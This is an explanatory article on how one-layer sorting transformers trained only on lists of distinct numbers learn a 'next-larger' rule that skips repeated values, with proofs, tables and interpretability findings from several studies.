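# Repeated values as a test of what sorting transformers have learned

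## The sorting task, the small transformers trained on it, and what a tie is

Sorting a list means putting its elements in order without adding or dropping any. The list [3, 3, 5] is already in order, so a correct sorting program returns it unchanged. A program that returns [3, 5] has dropped an element. Researchers have trained small neural networks to sort numbers, many of them only on lists without repeated values. The procedure that researchers later found in the weights of these networks goes from each value to the next larger one, so it skips the second 3.

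The networks are single-layer versions of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Researchers use them to practise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. Sorting suits this purpose because its correct answers and the algorithms that produce them are already known, so researchers can compare any procedure they find in the weights with those algorithms. The model analysed in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) comes from a public challenge that Callum McDougall set in 2023. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series inspired by McDougall's, was still running in 2026 and includes a puzzle about a model that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten.

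### What a correct sort must satisfy

A correct sort meets two conditions. The order condition is that the output never decreases, so $y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n$. The multiset condition is that the output and input are the same multiset, a collection in which order doesn't matter but the number of times each value occurs (its multiplicity) does. The *Multiset* chapter of Software Foundations, an online textbook on formal proofs about programs, represents a multiset as a function $m$ from values to counts. For [3, 3, 5], $m(3) = 2$, $m(5) = 1$ and $m$ is zero everywhere else. For [3, 5], $m(3) = 1$, so the two lists are different multisets.

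Neither condition implies the other. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies the order condition, and a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the multiset condition. If the definition used "set" instead of "multiset", [3, 5] would pass as a sorted version of [3, 3, 5], because both lists have the same set of values, {3, 5}.

A tie is two or more equal values in one input list. A distinct list is a list with no ties.

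### Selection sort and its loop invariant

Selection sort is about the simplest algorithm that meets both conditions. It starts with an empty output and a remainder, which is the whole input. At each step it moves one copy of the remainder's smallest element to the end of the output, and it stops when the remainder is empty. On [3, 3, 5] it runs as follows.

| Steps done | Output | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- |
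| 0 | [ ] | [3, 3, 5] |
| 1 | [3] | [3, 5] |
| 2 | [3, 3] | [5] |
| 3 | [3, 3, 5] | [ ] |

The usual way to prove such a procedure correct is to find a loop invariant, which University of Washington's *Reference for Lecture 2* defines as a property that is true right before the loop starts and after every iteration. For selection sort the invariant is this: after $k$ steps the output holds the $k$ smallest elements in order, counted with multiplicity, and the remainder is the input minus the output. In terms of counts, the last part is an equation that must hold for every value $v$:

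$$m_{\text{input}}(v) = m_{\text{output}}(v) + m_{\text{remainder}}(v).$$

The statement holds before the first step, because the output is empty and the remainder is the whole input. Each step moves the minimum of the remainder to the end of the output. The output already holds the smallest elements, so the new element is at least as large as all of them and the output stays in order. The step moves one copy from the remainder to the output, so the sum of the counts stays the same. After $n$ steps the remainder is empty, so by the equation the output and the input are the same multiset.

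UBC's course handout *Loop invariant for selectionSort* lists "the output so far is in order" as an insufficient invariant and leaves the reason to the student. On [3, 3, 5], for example, an output of [5] after one step is in order, but no later steps can make it correct. A program that removes every copy of the smallest element at once has a subtler fault. It outputs [3] and then [3, 5], which are both in order, but the equation fails at $v = 3$ from the first step onward, because the input has two copies, the output has one and the remainder has none.

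Even people who write proofs can easily leave out ties. The UBC handout assumes that all strings in the list are distinct, so that it can use "increasing" instead of "non-decreasing", and it describes the set of strings as staying the same. University of Toronto's *Selection Sort* describes the sorted part as smaller than everything still to come, which is wrong when values tie, but its code correctly uses ≤.

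### Which copy, and when it matters

When selection sort runs on bare numbers, it can take either of the two 3s first. The output is the same either way, and the procedure needs only the number of remaining 3s to continue.

When elements carry other data, it matters which copy of a repeated value goes where. If the records (3, red), (3, blue) and (5, green) are sorted by number, either order of the red and blue records meets both conditions. A stable sort keeps records with equal keys in their input order, here red before blue. Some correct sorts are not stable, such as a common version of selection sort that works within the list and swaps the smallest remaining element to the front of the unsorted part. Given the keys 2, 2, 1, it swaps the first 2 with the 1, which puts that 2 after the other.

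The sorting transformers described here output only number tokens, so their output can't show whether they sorted stably, meaning that they kept equal values in their original order. When a model fails on a tie, the error is always that it output the repeated value too many or too few times.

### The one-layer attention model

The sorting studies use the terminology of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer operates on tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Here each number is one token, and the vocabulary also includes one or more special tokens. The model stores a vector for each token, called the token embedding, and a vector for each position in the sequence, called the positional embedding. The vector at position $i$ starts as the sum of the two, $x_i = e(t_i) + p_i$. Two 3s in the same list therefore start with the same token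 embedding and differ only in their positional embeddings.

An attention head then moves information between positions. For position $i$ it computes a score against each position $j$ from which it may read, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}.$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that training sets, and $d_h$ is the dimension of the head. The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1 over $j$. With them the head forms a weighted sum, $\sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$, and adds it to $x_i$. If there are several heads, they work in parallel and their results add. Last, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at each position into one number per vocabulary entry, the logit of that entry. The token with the highest logit is the model's prediction. (Many models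 also rescale their vectors by layer normalisation, which the formulas leave out.)

Elhage and colleagues split the work of a head into two parts. The QK circuit decides how strongly one token attends to another. The OV circuit decides what an attended token adds to the prediction. In a model with a single layer, one can multiply out the matrices and write each circuit as a table with a row and a column for every token. In the notation of Urdshals and Urdshals, where $W_E$ is the matrix of token embeddings,

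$$W_{QK} = W_E W_Q W_K^{T} W_E^{T}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_E W_V W_O W_U.$$

The entry in row 3, column 5 of the QK table contributes to the attention score from a position holding a 3 to a position holding a 5. The entry in row 5, column 5 of the OV table is how much a 5 would change the logit of 5 if it had all the attention. Large positive numbers along the diagonal of the OV table mean that the head copies whatever it attends to.

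These tables make the sorting models readable. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV half of a standard head opaque because the vector that the head moves has no coordinates a person could name. In a one-layer sorter, however, the OV path ends directly at the logits of named numbers. The tables' small size also helps. With the 52 tokens of the Urdshals model, each table has 2,704 entries, compared with about 2.5 billion for the vocabulary of about 50,000 that Elhage and colleagues worked with.

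Reading a QK table entry by entry has limits. The table leaves out the positional embeddings, which add their own terms to the scores. The softmax also divides by a sum over all visible tokens, so the weight on any one token depends on what else is in the list. Elhage and colleagues mention this in a side remark, but it will be central for lists with ties.

The formulas don't specify which positions $j$ the sum covers. In causal attention it covers only position $i$ and earlier positions, while in bidirectional attention it covers all positions. A causal model cannot in general replace each number in the unsorted list with the number that belongs there in sorted order, because the smallest number may come last, and the first position cannot read it. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) uses the same fact in an impossibility proof for a related task.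 Every reordering except the one that leaves every element in place moves some element from a later position to an earlier one, and the causal mask blocks that transfer.

### The training format

Causal sorters get round this by training on sequences that consist of the unsorted input, a separator token, and the sorted output. For the list 8, 3, 5, the sequence is 8, 3, 5, separator, 3, 5, 8. The model predicts the next token at each position, and it has access to the entire input when it predicts the first sorted value.

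Urdshals and Urdshals count only some of the model's predictions in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss here is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the correct token a high probability. They exclude the positions of the unsorted numbers, because those numbers are random and the model can't learn to predict them, and the final position, because nothing is left to predict. In their usual format of ten numbers, ten of the 21 positions count, from the separator to the second-to-last position. The same format for [3, 3, 5] looks like this.

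| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | 3 | 3 | 5 | separator | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Correct prediction | – | – | – | 3 | 3 | 5 | – |

The current token is 3 at both positions 5 and 6, but the correct predictions differ, so the current value alone does not determine the next token.

The Urdshals model was trained on lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50, so it never had to sort a repeated value. It has two heads of dimension 48 and vectors of length 96. *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, by MatthewBaggins, likewise describes a one-layer model for lists of non-repeating tokens. In a bootcamp project in January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained models on lists with and without repeats. These models all had one head, vectors of length 56 and around 15,000 parameters. Training on 5,000 batches of 1,024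 lists took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

| Model | Attention | Values | List length | Ties in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urdshals and Urdshals, baseline | causal | 0–50 | 10 | no |
| Qi and Zhong, distinct lists | causal | 0–14 | 10 | no |
| Qi and Zhong, repeats allowed | causal | 0–9 | 10 | yes |
| Qi and Zhong, bidirectional | bidirectional | 0–9 | 1 to 10 | yes |

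The bidirectional model instead takes the unsorted list between a start token and an end token, followed by padding. It predicts the smallest number at the first number's position, the next in order at the second number's position, and so on. It produces all outputs at once, so none can depend on the others.

### Teacher forcing and free-running generation

In a causal model the outputs do depend on what stands before them, and there are two ways to supply it. Under teacher forcing, each prediction follows the correct earlier outputs, whatever the model itself predicted there. In free-running generation the model receives its own earlier outputs. If $x$ is the input list, $y$ the correct sort and $\hat y$ what the model produces, then

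$$\text{teacher forcing: } \hat y_k \text{ from } (x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}); \qquad \text{free running: } \hat y_k \text{ from } (x, \hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_{k-1}).$$

The training format above is teacher forcing, since the sorted half of each sequence is the true one. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces the method to Williams and Zipser in 1989. Teacher forcing speeds up training. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) explains, for time-series models, that a network trained on its own predictions accumulates errors over the steps, especially early in training, when nearly all its predictions are bad. However, a teacher-forced model never receives its own mistakes as input until it generates output on its own. Researchers on language generation disagree about how much harm this does in practice. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that errors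 do accumulate in models trained this way, and that perplexity, a standard score computed on correct text, does not capture this accumulation.

The choice between teacher forcing and free-running generation changes what a test of ties measures. Suppose a model sorting [3, 3, 5] makes a single mistake, predicting 5 where the second 3 belongs. Under teacher forcing, the tester replaces the wrong 5 with the correct 3 before the model predicts the final 5, so the recorded predictions are 3, 5, 5, with one error in three. In free-running generation, the wrong 5 stays in the sequence, and no third output can make the list correct. A 3 gives the right multiset in the wrong order, a 5 keeps the order but leaves out a 3, and any other value also gets the multiset wrong. Both modes can therefore produce 3, 5, 5, but under teacher forcing the model gets the last 5 right only because the tester put the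 missing 3 back.

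## What lists without ties leave undetermined

Most published sorting models were trained only on lists whose values all differ, so they have to sort a list like [3, 3, 5] with a procedure they learned without seeing ties. Their training lists are consistent with a correct sorting procedure, but equally consistent with several that fail when a value repeats.

### How researchers drew the lists

Of the one-layer sorters introduced so far, only two of the three kinds that Qi and Zhong trained were ever given lists with ties. Mateusz Bagiński and Gabin Kolly, who published under the account name MatthewBaggins, varied the length of their lists and the range of values from model to model. The announcement of McDougall's challenge, *Mech Interp Challenge October Deciphering the Sorted List*, illustrates the task with six different numbers.

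In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues trained two-layer models without positional embeddings on integers drawn without replacement. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a study of how transformers learn arithmetic, includes models that sort four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9999.

The last column of the table gives the calculated chance that a list contains a tie if every number is drawn independently and uniformly from the range.

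| Model | Numbers per list | Range | Ties in training | Chance of a tie under independent draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bagiński and Kolly | fixed for each model | varied | none | – |
| Urdshals and Urdshals, on McDougall's set-up | 10 | 0–50 | none | 61% |
| Qi and Zhong, distinct lists | 10 | 0–14 | none | 98% |
| Gatmiry and colleagues, main sorting task | 16 | 1–256 | none | 38% |
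| *Shattered Compositionality*, uniform sampling | 4 | 0–9999 | possible but rare | 0.06% |
| Qi and Zhong, causal, repeats allowed | 10 | 0–9 | yes | 99.96% |
| Qi and Zhong, bidirectional | 1 to 10 | 0–9 | yes | 63% |

The 61% comes from the birthday problem. The first of ten numbers can be anything, the second differs from it with probability 50/51, the third differs from both with probability 49/51, and so on:

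$$P(\text{no tie}) = \prod_{i=0}^{9} \frac{51-i}{51} \approx 0.39.$$

Ten numbers form 45 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/51, so most lists contain a match. The no-repeat rule removes about three in five of the lists that uniform sampling would produce. It removes a larger share of the possible sorted outputs. There are about 75.4 billion multisets of ten values from 0 to 50, and only 12.8 billion of them, or 17%, have no repeated value.

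Qi and Zhong's distinct task shows that a thorough test can still miss ties. Ten different numbers from 0 to 9 always give the same sorted output, so they widened the range to 0–14, which gives 3,003 sorted outputs. Each came up about 1,700 times over the 5,000 training batches. The trained model then passed every case, up to reordering of the input. But the same range allows 1,961,256 multisets of ten values, so the complete test covered 0.15% of the multisets a sorter for this range should handle.

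A model doesn't necessarily learn about ties just because its training data allows them. With four independent draws from 0 to 9999, about one list in 1,700 contains a tie. *Shattered Compositionality* reports that models trained on such lists sorted lists from the same distribution perfectly but did poorly on numbers close together. On lists with one number each of one, two, three and four digits, accuracy stayed below 10% throughout training. Uniform sampling produces about one such list in 57,000. The researchers switched to a training set that balanced closeness and length.

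Qi and Zhong had a similar problem with ties. They first drew ten numbers uniformly from 0 to 9, so nearly every list contained a tie, but the causal model did badly on inputs such as five 0s and five 1s. Only about one in 217,000 lists drawn this way has exactly two different digits. They therefore switched to picking a subset of the digits first and then drawing the list from that subset.

Gatmiry and colleagues leave ties out of their sorting task because, they write, a single attention layer without positional encodings can't sort lists with ties, which require the model to keep track of how many copies to output. For example, one sequence might have the input [3, 3, 5] and the outputs 3, 3 so far, and another the input [3, 3, 3, 5] and only the output 3 so far. Both sequences contain four 3s, one 5 and one separator, and both end in 3. Without information about position, a single attention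 layer must make the same prediction for both, but the correct next output is 5 for the first and 3 for the second.

This example depends on the two lists having different lengths. If every list has the same known length and the earlier outputs are correct, the token counts determine how many 3s are still to come. The objection therefore applies most strongly to models meant to sort lists longer than those in training, which is what Gatmiry and colleagues wanted. It doesn't explain why the fixed-length models with positional embeddings were also trained on lists without ties.

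### Two specifications with the same loss

The output of a correct sort never decreases and has the same multiset of values as the input. Under a different specification, the output strictly increases and has the same set of values as the input. A program that meets this second specification sorts the list after deleting repeats, so it turns [3, 3, 5] into [3, 5].

The two specifications are equivalent when the input list has no repeated values. Suppose the output never decreases and has the same multiset of values as the input. Each value then appears only once in the output, so the output is strictly increasing. It also has the same set of values as the input, so it meets the second specification.

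Conversely, suppose the output strictly increases and has the same set of values as the input. Because it strictly increases, the output never decreases and contains each of its values exactly once. The input also contains each of its values once, so the two lists are the same multiset.

For a training list $x$ with correct output $y$, the loss is

$$L(x, y) = -\sum_{k} \log p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

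If $x$ has no repeated values, the correct output $y$ is the same whether the researcher wants the model to sort the list or to sort it and delete repeats. At any given setting of the weights, both tasks therefore give the same loss and the same gradient, which the training algorithm uses to update the weights. Training on more lists without repeats doesn't help distinguish the tasks, and neither does validating on new ones.

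Training on lists of distinct numbers does, however, discourage repetition. In every target sequence, the number after 3 is larger than 3, so any probability the model gives to a second 3 lowers the probability of the correct answer and raises the loss. A full sorter avoids this penalty by checking that the input contains only one 3, but a model can also avoid it without that check by never outputting the same number twice in a row.

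Urdshals and Urdshals describe their data by the gap between neighbouring elements of the sorted list, which averages about 4.7 in their baseline. A tie is a gap of 0, and the smallest possible gap in a list without ties is 1. Their models were sensitive to the distribution of gaps. A model trained on lists with an average gap of 2.2 had a considerably larger loss on the baseline lists. Good performance at one typical spacing therefore didn't fully carry over even to another spacing that occurs in training, and a gap of 0 never occurs in either data set because both contain only distinct lists.

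### Rules that agree until a value repeats

Several procedures sort every list of distinct values correctly but give different results on [3, 3, 5]. The next-larger rule outputs the smallest input value strictly greater than the value just output. Researchers have repeatedly found this rule in the weights of models trained on lists of distinct values. Another procedure places each element separately, counting the smaller elements in the input and using that count as the element's position, starting from 0.

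*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Its sorting example, sort_unique, uses the second procedure. One attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it count the tokens smaller than each token, and a second attention layer moves each token to the position given by its count. The program is restricted to unique tokens, as its name indicates, and the paper supplies a separate version for duplicates.

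| Rule | Output on [3, 3, 5] |
| --- | --- |
| Selection sort | 3, 3, 5 |
| Next-larger rule | 3, 5, undefined |
| Position = number of smaller elements | 3, undefined, 5 |
| Position = number of elements no larger, minus 1 | undefined, 3, 5 |
| Sort only the values that occur once | 5, undefined, undefined |

For an input of two 3s and a 5, the next-larger rule outputs 3 and then 5, after which the input has no larger value. A rule that positions each element by counting the smaller ones puts both 3s at position 0, since nothing is smaller than 3. It puts the 5 at position 2, since two elements are smaller, and leaves position 1 empty. Counting the elements that are no larger and subtracting 1 puts both 3s at position 1 instead and leaves position 0 empty.

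A transformer always gives some token the highest logit, so a model that follows one of these rules will still output a number where the rule is undefined. The rule doesn't determine which number.

The errors also occur in different places. If a value occurs $m$ times, the next-larger rule moves every later element $m-1$ places to the left. Counting smaller elements leaves $m-1$ empty positions but puts every later element in the correct position. A tester who records only whether the whole list is correct will score both as failures and be unable to tell them apart.

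Gatmiry and colleagues found that training doesn't always arrive at the same procedure, which makes these alternatives matter more. They kept the training data and its order fixed and changed only the initial weights. All the models sorted lists of the training length essentially perfectly, but when the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models kept their full accuracy and the others fell to around zero. In one setting, with 100 runs per condition, 26% of the models relied on the second layer. That share rose to 100% when the researchers raised the scale of the second layer's initial weights from 0.01 to 0.013, and fell to 0% when they instead raised the first layer's scale to 0.012.

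Models that use both attention layers can sort lists of consecutive integers, such as a shuffled 40, 41, …, 55, but models that use only the first layer can't. With 16 numbers from 1 to 256, there are 241 such runs among about $10^{25}$ possible sets. Training used about 250 million lists, so in all likelihood it never included a run. A model could therefore have perfect accuracy during training whether or not it could sort runs. This sampling can produce runs, but it can never produce a list with ties.

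### When distinct lists do settle ties

For some kinds of program, correctly sorting every list of distinct numbers guarantees correctly sorting lists with ties. One example is a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparators that each take the numbers at two chosen positions and put the smaller one first. A network can sort three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. On [5, 3, 3] this gives [3, 5, 3], then [3, 3, 5], and the last comparator changes nothing.

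Such a network can't drop an element. The minimum and maximum of 3 and 3 are both 3, so each comparator leaves the multiset unchanged. Only the order condition could fail on a tie, and continuity rules that out. A function is continuous if its output changes arbitrarily little when its input changes little enough. Minimum and maximum are continuous, and so is any function built from them.

Suppose that a network $N$ sorts every distinct list of real numbers, and let $x$ be a list with ties. Separate the equal elements by adding a small amount to each, larger for later positions:

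$$x^{\varepsilon}_i = x_i + i\,\varepsilon.$$

For every sufficiently small $\varepsilon > 0$ the new list is distinct, and its sorted order is always the same rearrangement $\pi$ of the positions, because elements that were equal now follow their input order. Since $N$ sorts distinct lists,

$$N(x^{\varepsilon}) = \left(x^{\varepsilon}_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x^{\varepsilon}_{\pi(n)}\right).$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the left side approaches $N(x)$ by continuity, and the right side approaches $(x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(n)})$. This limit is a rearrangement of $x$, and it is nondecreasing because it is a limit of nondecreasing lists. So $N$ sorts $x$ as well.

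The argument works because lists of distinct values are dense among lists of real numbers, so any list with a tie has lists without ties arbitrarily close to it. Comparators respond only to which number is larger (the zero-one principle for sorting networks rests on the same property), so testing a network on the orderings of $1, \dots, n$ is enough to establish that it sorts every list of $n$ distinct real numbers.

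The next-larger rule fails the continuity requirement, so no combination of minimum and maximum can compute it. On [3, 3 + ε, 5], its second output is 3 + ε, which approaches 3 as ε shrinks to 0, but at ε = 0 the second output jumps to 5.

A program with branches can. This one sorts two numbers:

```
if a < b: return [a, b]
if b < a: return [b, a]
return [a]
```

The program sorts every pair of different real numbers correctly, but it returns [3] for the list [3, 3]. Its last line runs only when both comparisons fail, which happens only when the numbers are equal. The program has no explicit equality test, so a reviewer can't rule out this fault by searching for one.

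Some branching programs avoid this problem. Suppose a program sorts every distinct list correctly, compares elements only with "<", and outputs a rearrangement of the input that depends only on the answers. It must also sort a list $x$ with ties correctly if some distinct list $z$ gets the same answers. Moving from $x$ a small fraction of the way towards $z$ gives a distinct list with the same answers, so the program sorts it using the same rearrangement it applies to $x$. Letting the fraction shrink to zero shows that this rearrangement also sorts $x$, just as for the network. The program can therefore fail only on lists with ties that get a combination of answers no distinct list can produce.

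Training a transformer to sort number tokens in lists without ties does not guarantee how it will handle ties. Its inputs come from a finite vocabulary with no token between 3 and 4, so the tie-free lists closest in value to [3, 3, 5], such as [3, 4, 5], differ from it by a whole token. No sequence of tie-free lists approaches [3, 3, 5], so the output there can't be determined as a limit. The logits do depend continuously on the embedding vectors, but this doesn't settle the output either, because the vectors for 3 and 4 are separate learned parameters. A wider range of values doesn't help as long as each number remains one token, because the smallest gap is still 1.

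The models of Gatmiry and colleagues that rely on a single attention layer give little reason to think that lists with small gaps prepare a model for ties. Although such lists come closest to having ties, the lists these models fail to sort are exactly those in which every gap is 1.

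## The next-larger rule and why it skips repeated values

Researchers who examined the weights of transformers trained on lists without repeated values found versions of the next-larger rule, which goes straight from 3 to 5 on [3, 3, 5]. No one seems to have published such a model's accuracy on lists with ties, so the claim that these models skip repeated values is an inference from their weights. That inference depends on the models following the rule, and the evidence that they do has exceptions that matter for ties.

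### How the circuit finds the next value

In an example from Urdshals and Urdshals, the sorted list contains 10, 12 and 15, and the model has just output 10. The attention head compares the current token, 10, with every token in view. In row 10 of the QK table, the entries are low for 10 and below, high just above 10, and then decrease as the values increase. The 12 therefore gets more attention than the 15. The large entries of the OV table lie on its diagonal, so attention to the 12 mostly raises the logit of 12. The model outputs 12, and the next step uses row 12. At the first step, the current token is the separator, which McDougall found attends to the smallest value in the list.

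Bagiński and Kolly, writing as MatthewBaggins, described the same pattern in their own models, where each token attended to tokens greater than itself and gave more weight to the closer ones. They saw this most clearly in models with one head, while models with more heads developed more complex algorithms.

The diagonal of the QK table matters most for ties. Once the model has output 10 from a list of distinct values, it can attend to two 10s, one in the unsorted input and one that is the current token. The OV circuit would copy either one if it received attention. Urdshals and Urdshals note that the QK table is zero on the diagonal, which suppresses the 10. The softmax turns a score of 0 into $e^0 = 1$ and weights it relative to the rest of the row, so a zero has this effect only because the entries for slightly larger values are well above it.

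Training on lists of distinct values penalises any repetition in the output, so a model that later receives [3, 3, 5] has been trained extensively to ignore 3s when the current token is 3.

### A model small enough to check on every list

The most complete evidence for the rule is in the weights of the one-head model that Qi and Zhong trained on distinct lists. The model had an average loss of 0.0006 and a perfect score on all 3,003 sorted outputs. The score alone doesn't identify the procedure, because a model trained on every sorted output could have memorised them.

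Qi and Zhong plotted the QK table and found it "upper-triangular". A token attends only to larger tokens and, roughly speaking, more to the smaller of these. Their plots show the raw entries, which the model divides by $\sqrt{56} \approx 7.5$ before the softmax. An entry has to be about 34 below the highest one for its token to receive a hundredth as much weight, so the two halves of the table must differ by a lot for a token to attend only to larger ones. In the OV table the largest values lie on the diagonal, so the head copies what it attends to.

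They then checked whether position changes any of this. The position of the attended token had minimal effect on the QK table. The position of the current token shifted attention slightly, towards larger values near the end of the list, but the differences in the table outweighed the shift. The positional embeddings made the same contribution to the output at every position. So in this model, the next output depends almost entirely on which values are in the context and which one came last.

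There is an exception to the triangular pattern. For a current value $q$, the model pays more attention to $q$ itself than to $q+6$ or anything higher. From $q+7$ upwards this does no harm, because ten different values from 0 to 14 leave out only five, so neighbours in the sorted list are never more than 6 apart. A gap of exactly 6 does occur, but only in the nine lists of the form

$$[0, 1, \dots, x,\; x+6, \dots, 14].$$

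The model still sorts these lists, even though its attention favours the wrong token. Qi and Zhong think this is because it was trained on all nine. The input with the highest loss was a reordering of one of them, [0, 6, 7, …, 14]. The next-larger rule therefore describes this model well for gaps of up to 5, but less well for gaps of 6.

Qi and Zhong also state that the method doesn't work with duplicates, because the next token may equal the current one. They don't report running this model on lists with duplicates.

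### Two heads, and values that lie close together

In McDougall's challenge model, one head handles values from about 28 to 37 and the other handles most of the rest. Urdshals and Urdshals call this vocabulary-splitting. In their own training runs, the two heads first copied overlapping ranges of numbers and only later handled separate ranges.

McDougall also found that when three values $x < y < z$ lie close together, $x$ often attends more to $z$ than to $y$, the correct next value. The model still predicts $y$ because, as the OV table shows, attention to a token raises the logits of slightly smaller values a little and lowers those of slightly larger values.

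Some invented numbers show how this works. Let $x$ give 40% of its attention to $y$ and 60% to $z$. Suppose full attention to a token adds 10 to its own logit, that full attention to $z$ also adds 4 to the logit of $y$, and that full attention to $y$ takes 3 off the logit of $z$. Then

$$\text{logit of } y: \; 0.4 \cdot 10 + 0.6 \cdot 4 = 6.4, \qquad \text{logit of } z: \; 0.6 \cdot 10 - 0.4 \cdot 3 = 4.8.$$

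The model predicts the value with less attention. Gatmiry and colleagues describe something similar in the subset of their two-layer models that sort with a single attention layer. The head attends most strongly to the next value and partly to larger ones, giving appreciable weight to about 3.6 tokens on average. When the token with the most attention is wrong, the model still predicts correctly. The researchers suspect that attention selects a set of candidates and that the later feed-forward layers choose among them. McDougall's model has no feed-forward layers, so its OV table has to make that choice.

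This refinement complicates the prediction for ties. If the input is [3, 3, 4] and the current token is 3, attention to the 4 also raises the logit of 3 a little. The model sorts distinct lists correctly, so this increase was never enough to produce a second 3 on those lists. The reported weights don't suggest that it would be enough on [3, 3, 4] either, but the gap between the logits of 4 and 3 may be smaller there than the gap between 20 and 3 on [3, 3, 20].

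Urdshals and Urdshals found a second form of specialisation, which they call copy-suppression, when they trained the same model on lists with closer values (an average gap of 2.2). One head copies numbers across the whole range. The other attends to nearly the same tokens, but its OV table has a negative diagonal, so it lowers the logits that the first head raises. When they replaced the second head's output with its average, accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose slightly. They conclude that this head makes the model a little more confident in answers that are already right.

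This head acts on the tokens that the copying head attends to, which are the next larger values. It doesn't keep track of what the model has already output, although its name might suggest a mechanism that stops the model from repeating itself, which would be directly relevant to ties.

Whether a second head matters seems to depend on the set-up. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 20 one-layer models with two heads, each large enough to sort alone, and all 20 lost most of their accuracy when the researchers removed one head. Vocabulary-splitting would have that effect, since the remaining head would not cover the removed head's range of numbers. In Urdshals and Urdshals's experiments, the outcome depended largely on the spread of the gaps in the training lists. With average gaps of 4 to 5 and no gap above 11, one head became almost inactive. With a maximum gap between 12 and 19, the models developed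 copy-suppression, and with a maximum of 21 or more, they developed vocabulary-splitting. In each of these arrangements, the heads attend to values above the current one.

### Gaps that training rarely covered

A tie is a gap of 0, and a list that contains one often has large gaps elsewhere. If ten values drawn from a fixed range include a repeat, at most nine of them are distinct, so the distinct values tend to be farther apart. The models' behavior at unusual gaps is therefore the closest available evidence of how they would behave on ties.

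Urdshals and Urdshals divided the part of the QK table above the diagonal into nine regions, according to which head copies the current value and which copies the next. The five regions that border the diagonal cover 99.1% of the predictions in the training data, with mean losses between 0.022 and 0.039. The other 0.9% are jumps to a much larger value. They fall in three regions further out, with mean losses of 0.30, 0.58 and 0.62. A loss of 0.62 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 54%, compared with 96 to 98% near the diagonal. These 0.9% of predictions account for about an eighth of the total loss.

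The ninth region never came up in the training data. Its entries rise from left to right, but the next-larger rule requires them to fall, so the model would attend more to the farther of two values in that region. The learned table therefore follows the rule only where the training lists required it.

In his challenge, *Mech Interp Challenge October Deciphering the Sorted List*, McDougall asked entrants for adversarial examples as well as an explanation of the model. The examples he gave afterwards were lists with large jumps, and he too attributed the failures to the rarity of such lists in training.

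Gatmiry and colleagues measured how large a jump the models can make. They built lists with one empty stretch between a value $v$ and the next value $v+g$, and scored only the prediction that has to cross it. Every model crossed gaps up to some size and failed abruptly beyond it. The limit was lower for models trained on longer lists, because longer lists drawn from the same range have smaller gaps.

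The relation to list length is reversed for small gaps between values. Models with one attention layer had an accuracy of 0.89 on 32 consecutive integers when trained on lists of 32 values, and 1.00 on 64 consecutive integers when trained on lists of 64. In *Shattered Compositionality*, the model that did poorly on close numbers was given four-digit numbers with the same first three digits.

A model that fails on gaps between values that it didn't see in training might also fail on ties for that reason alone, whatever procedure it uses. More varied training lists could fix that failure. But a model that uses the next-larger rule skips repeated values even when it carries out the rule perfectly.

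### One state, two correct answers

Suppose a sorter computes each output from two things only, the input list $x$ and the value $v$ that it output last. Write this as a function $f(x, v)$. To sort $x = [3, 3, 5]$ it must output a second 3 after the first, and a 5 after the second:

$$f(x, 3) = 3 \quad \text{and} \quad f(x, 3) = 5.$$

A function has one value for each argument, so no such $f$ exists. The next-larger rule satisfies only the second equation. A rule that repeats the last value whenever the input contains it twice satisfies only the first, so it never outputs the 5. More training, a larger network or a different set of lists can't help as long as the output depends only on $x$ and $v$.

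The same contradiction arises for every repeated value except the largest in the list. On [3, 5, 5], a sorter must satisfy $f(x, 3) = 5$ and $f(x, 5) = 5$, which are compatible because the list is complete after the second 5. It could satisfy both by outputting the next larger value, or the same value again if there is no larger one.

Chance doesn't rescue the rule either. If the sorter draws its output at random, and outputs 3 with probability $p$ whenever the last value was 3, it gets the two steps right with probability $p(1-p)$. This is at most 1/4, at $p = 1/2$. For a value that occurs $m$ times the best achievable probability is

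$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}\right)^{m-1},$$

which is 4/27, or about 15%, for three copies.

The argument applies to transformers only so far as they fit the description. In the training format for [3, 3, 5], the token 3 stands at positions 5 and 6, which a transformer could distinguish in two ways. The positional embeddings differ, and the sorted half contains one 3 at position 5 and two at position 6. The measurements by Qi and Zhong suggest that their transformer makes almost no use of position. Sorting distinct lists doesn't require it, because the last value and the input always determine the next output. The number of 3s the model can attend to still affects the softmax, even if the model has learned nothing about counting.

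### [3, 3, 5], step by step

The table follows a model that applies the next-larger rule exactly, starting at the separator.

| Position | Correct output | Current token, teacher forcing | Prediction | Current token, free-running | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | separator | 3 | separator | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | undefined |

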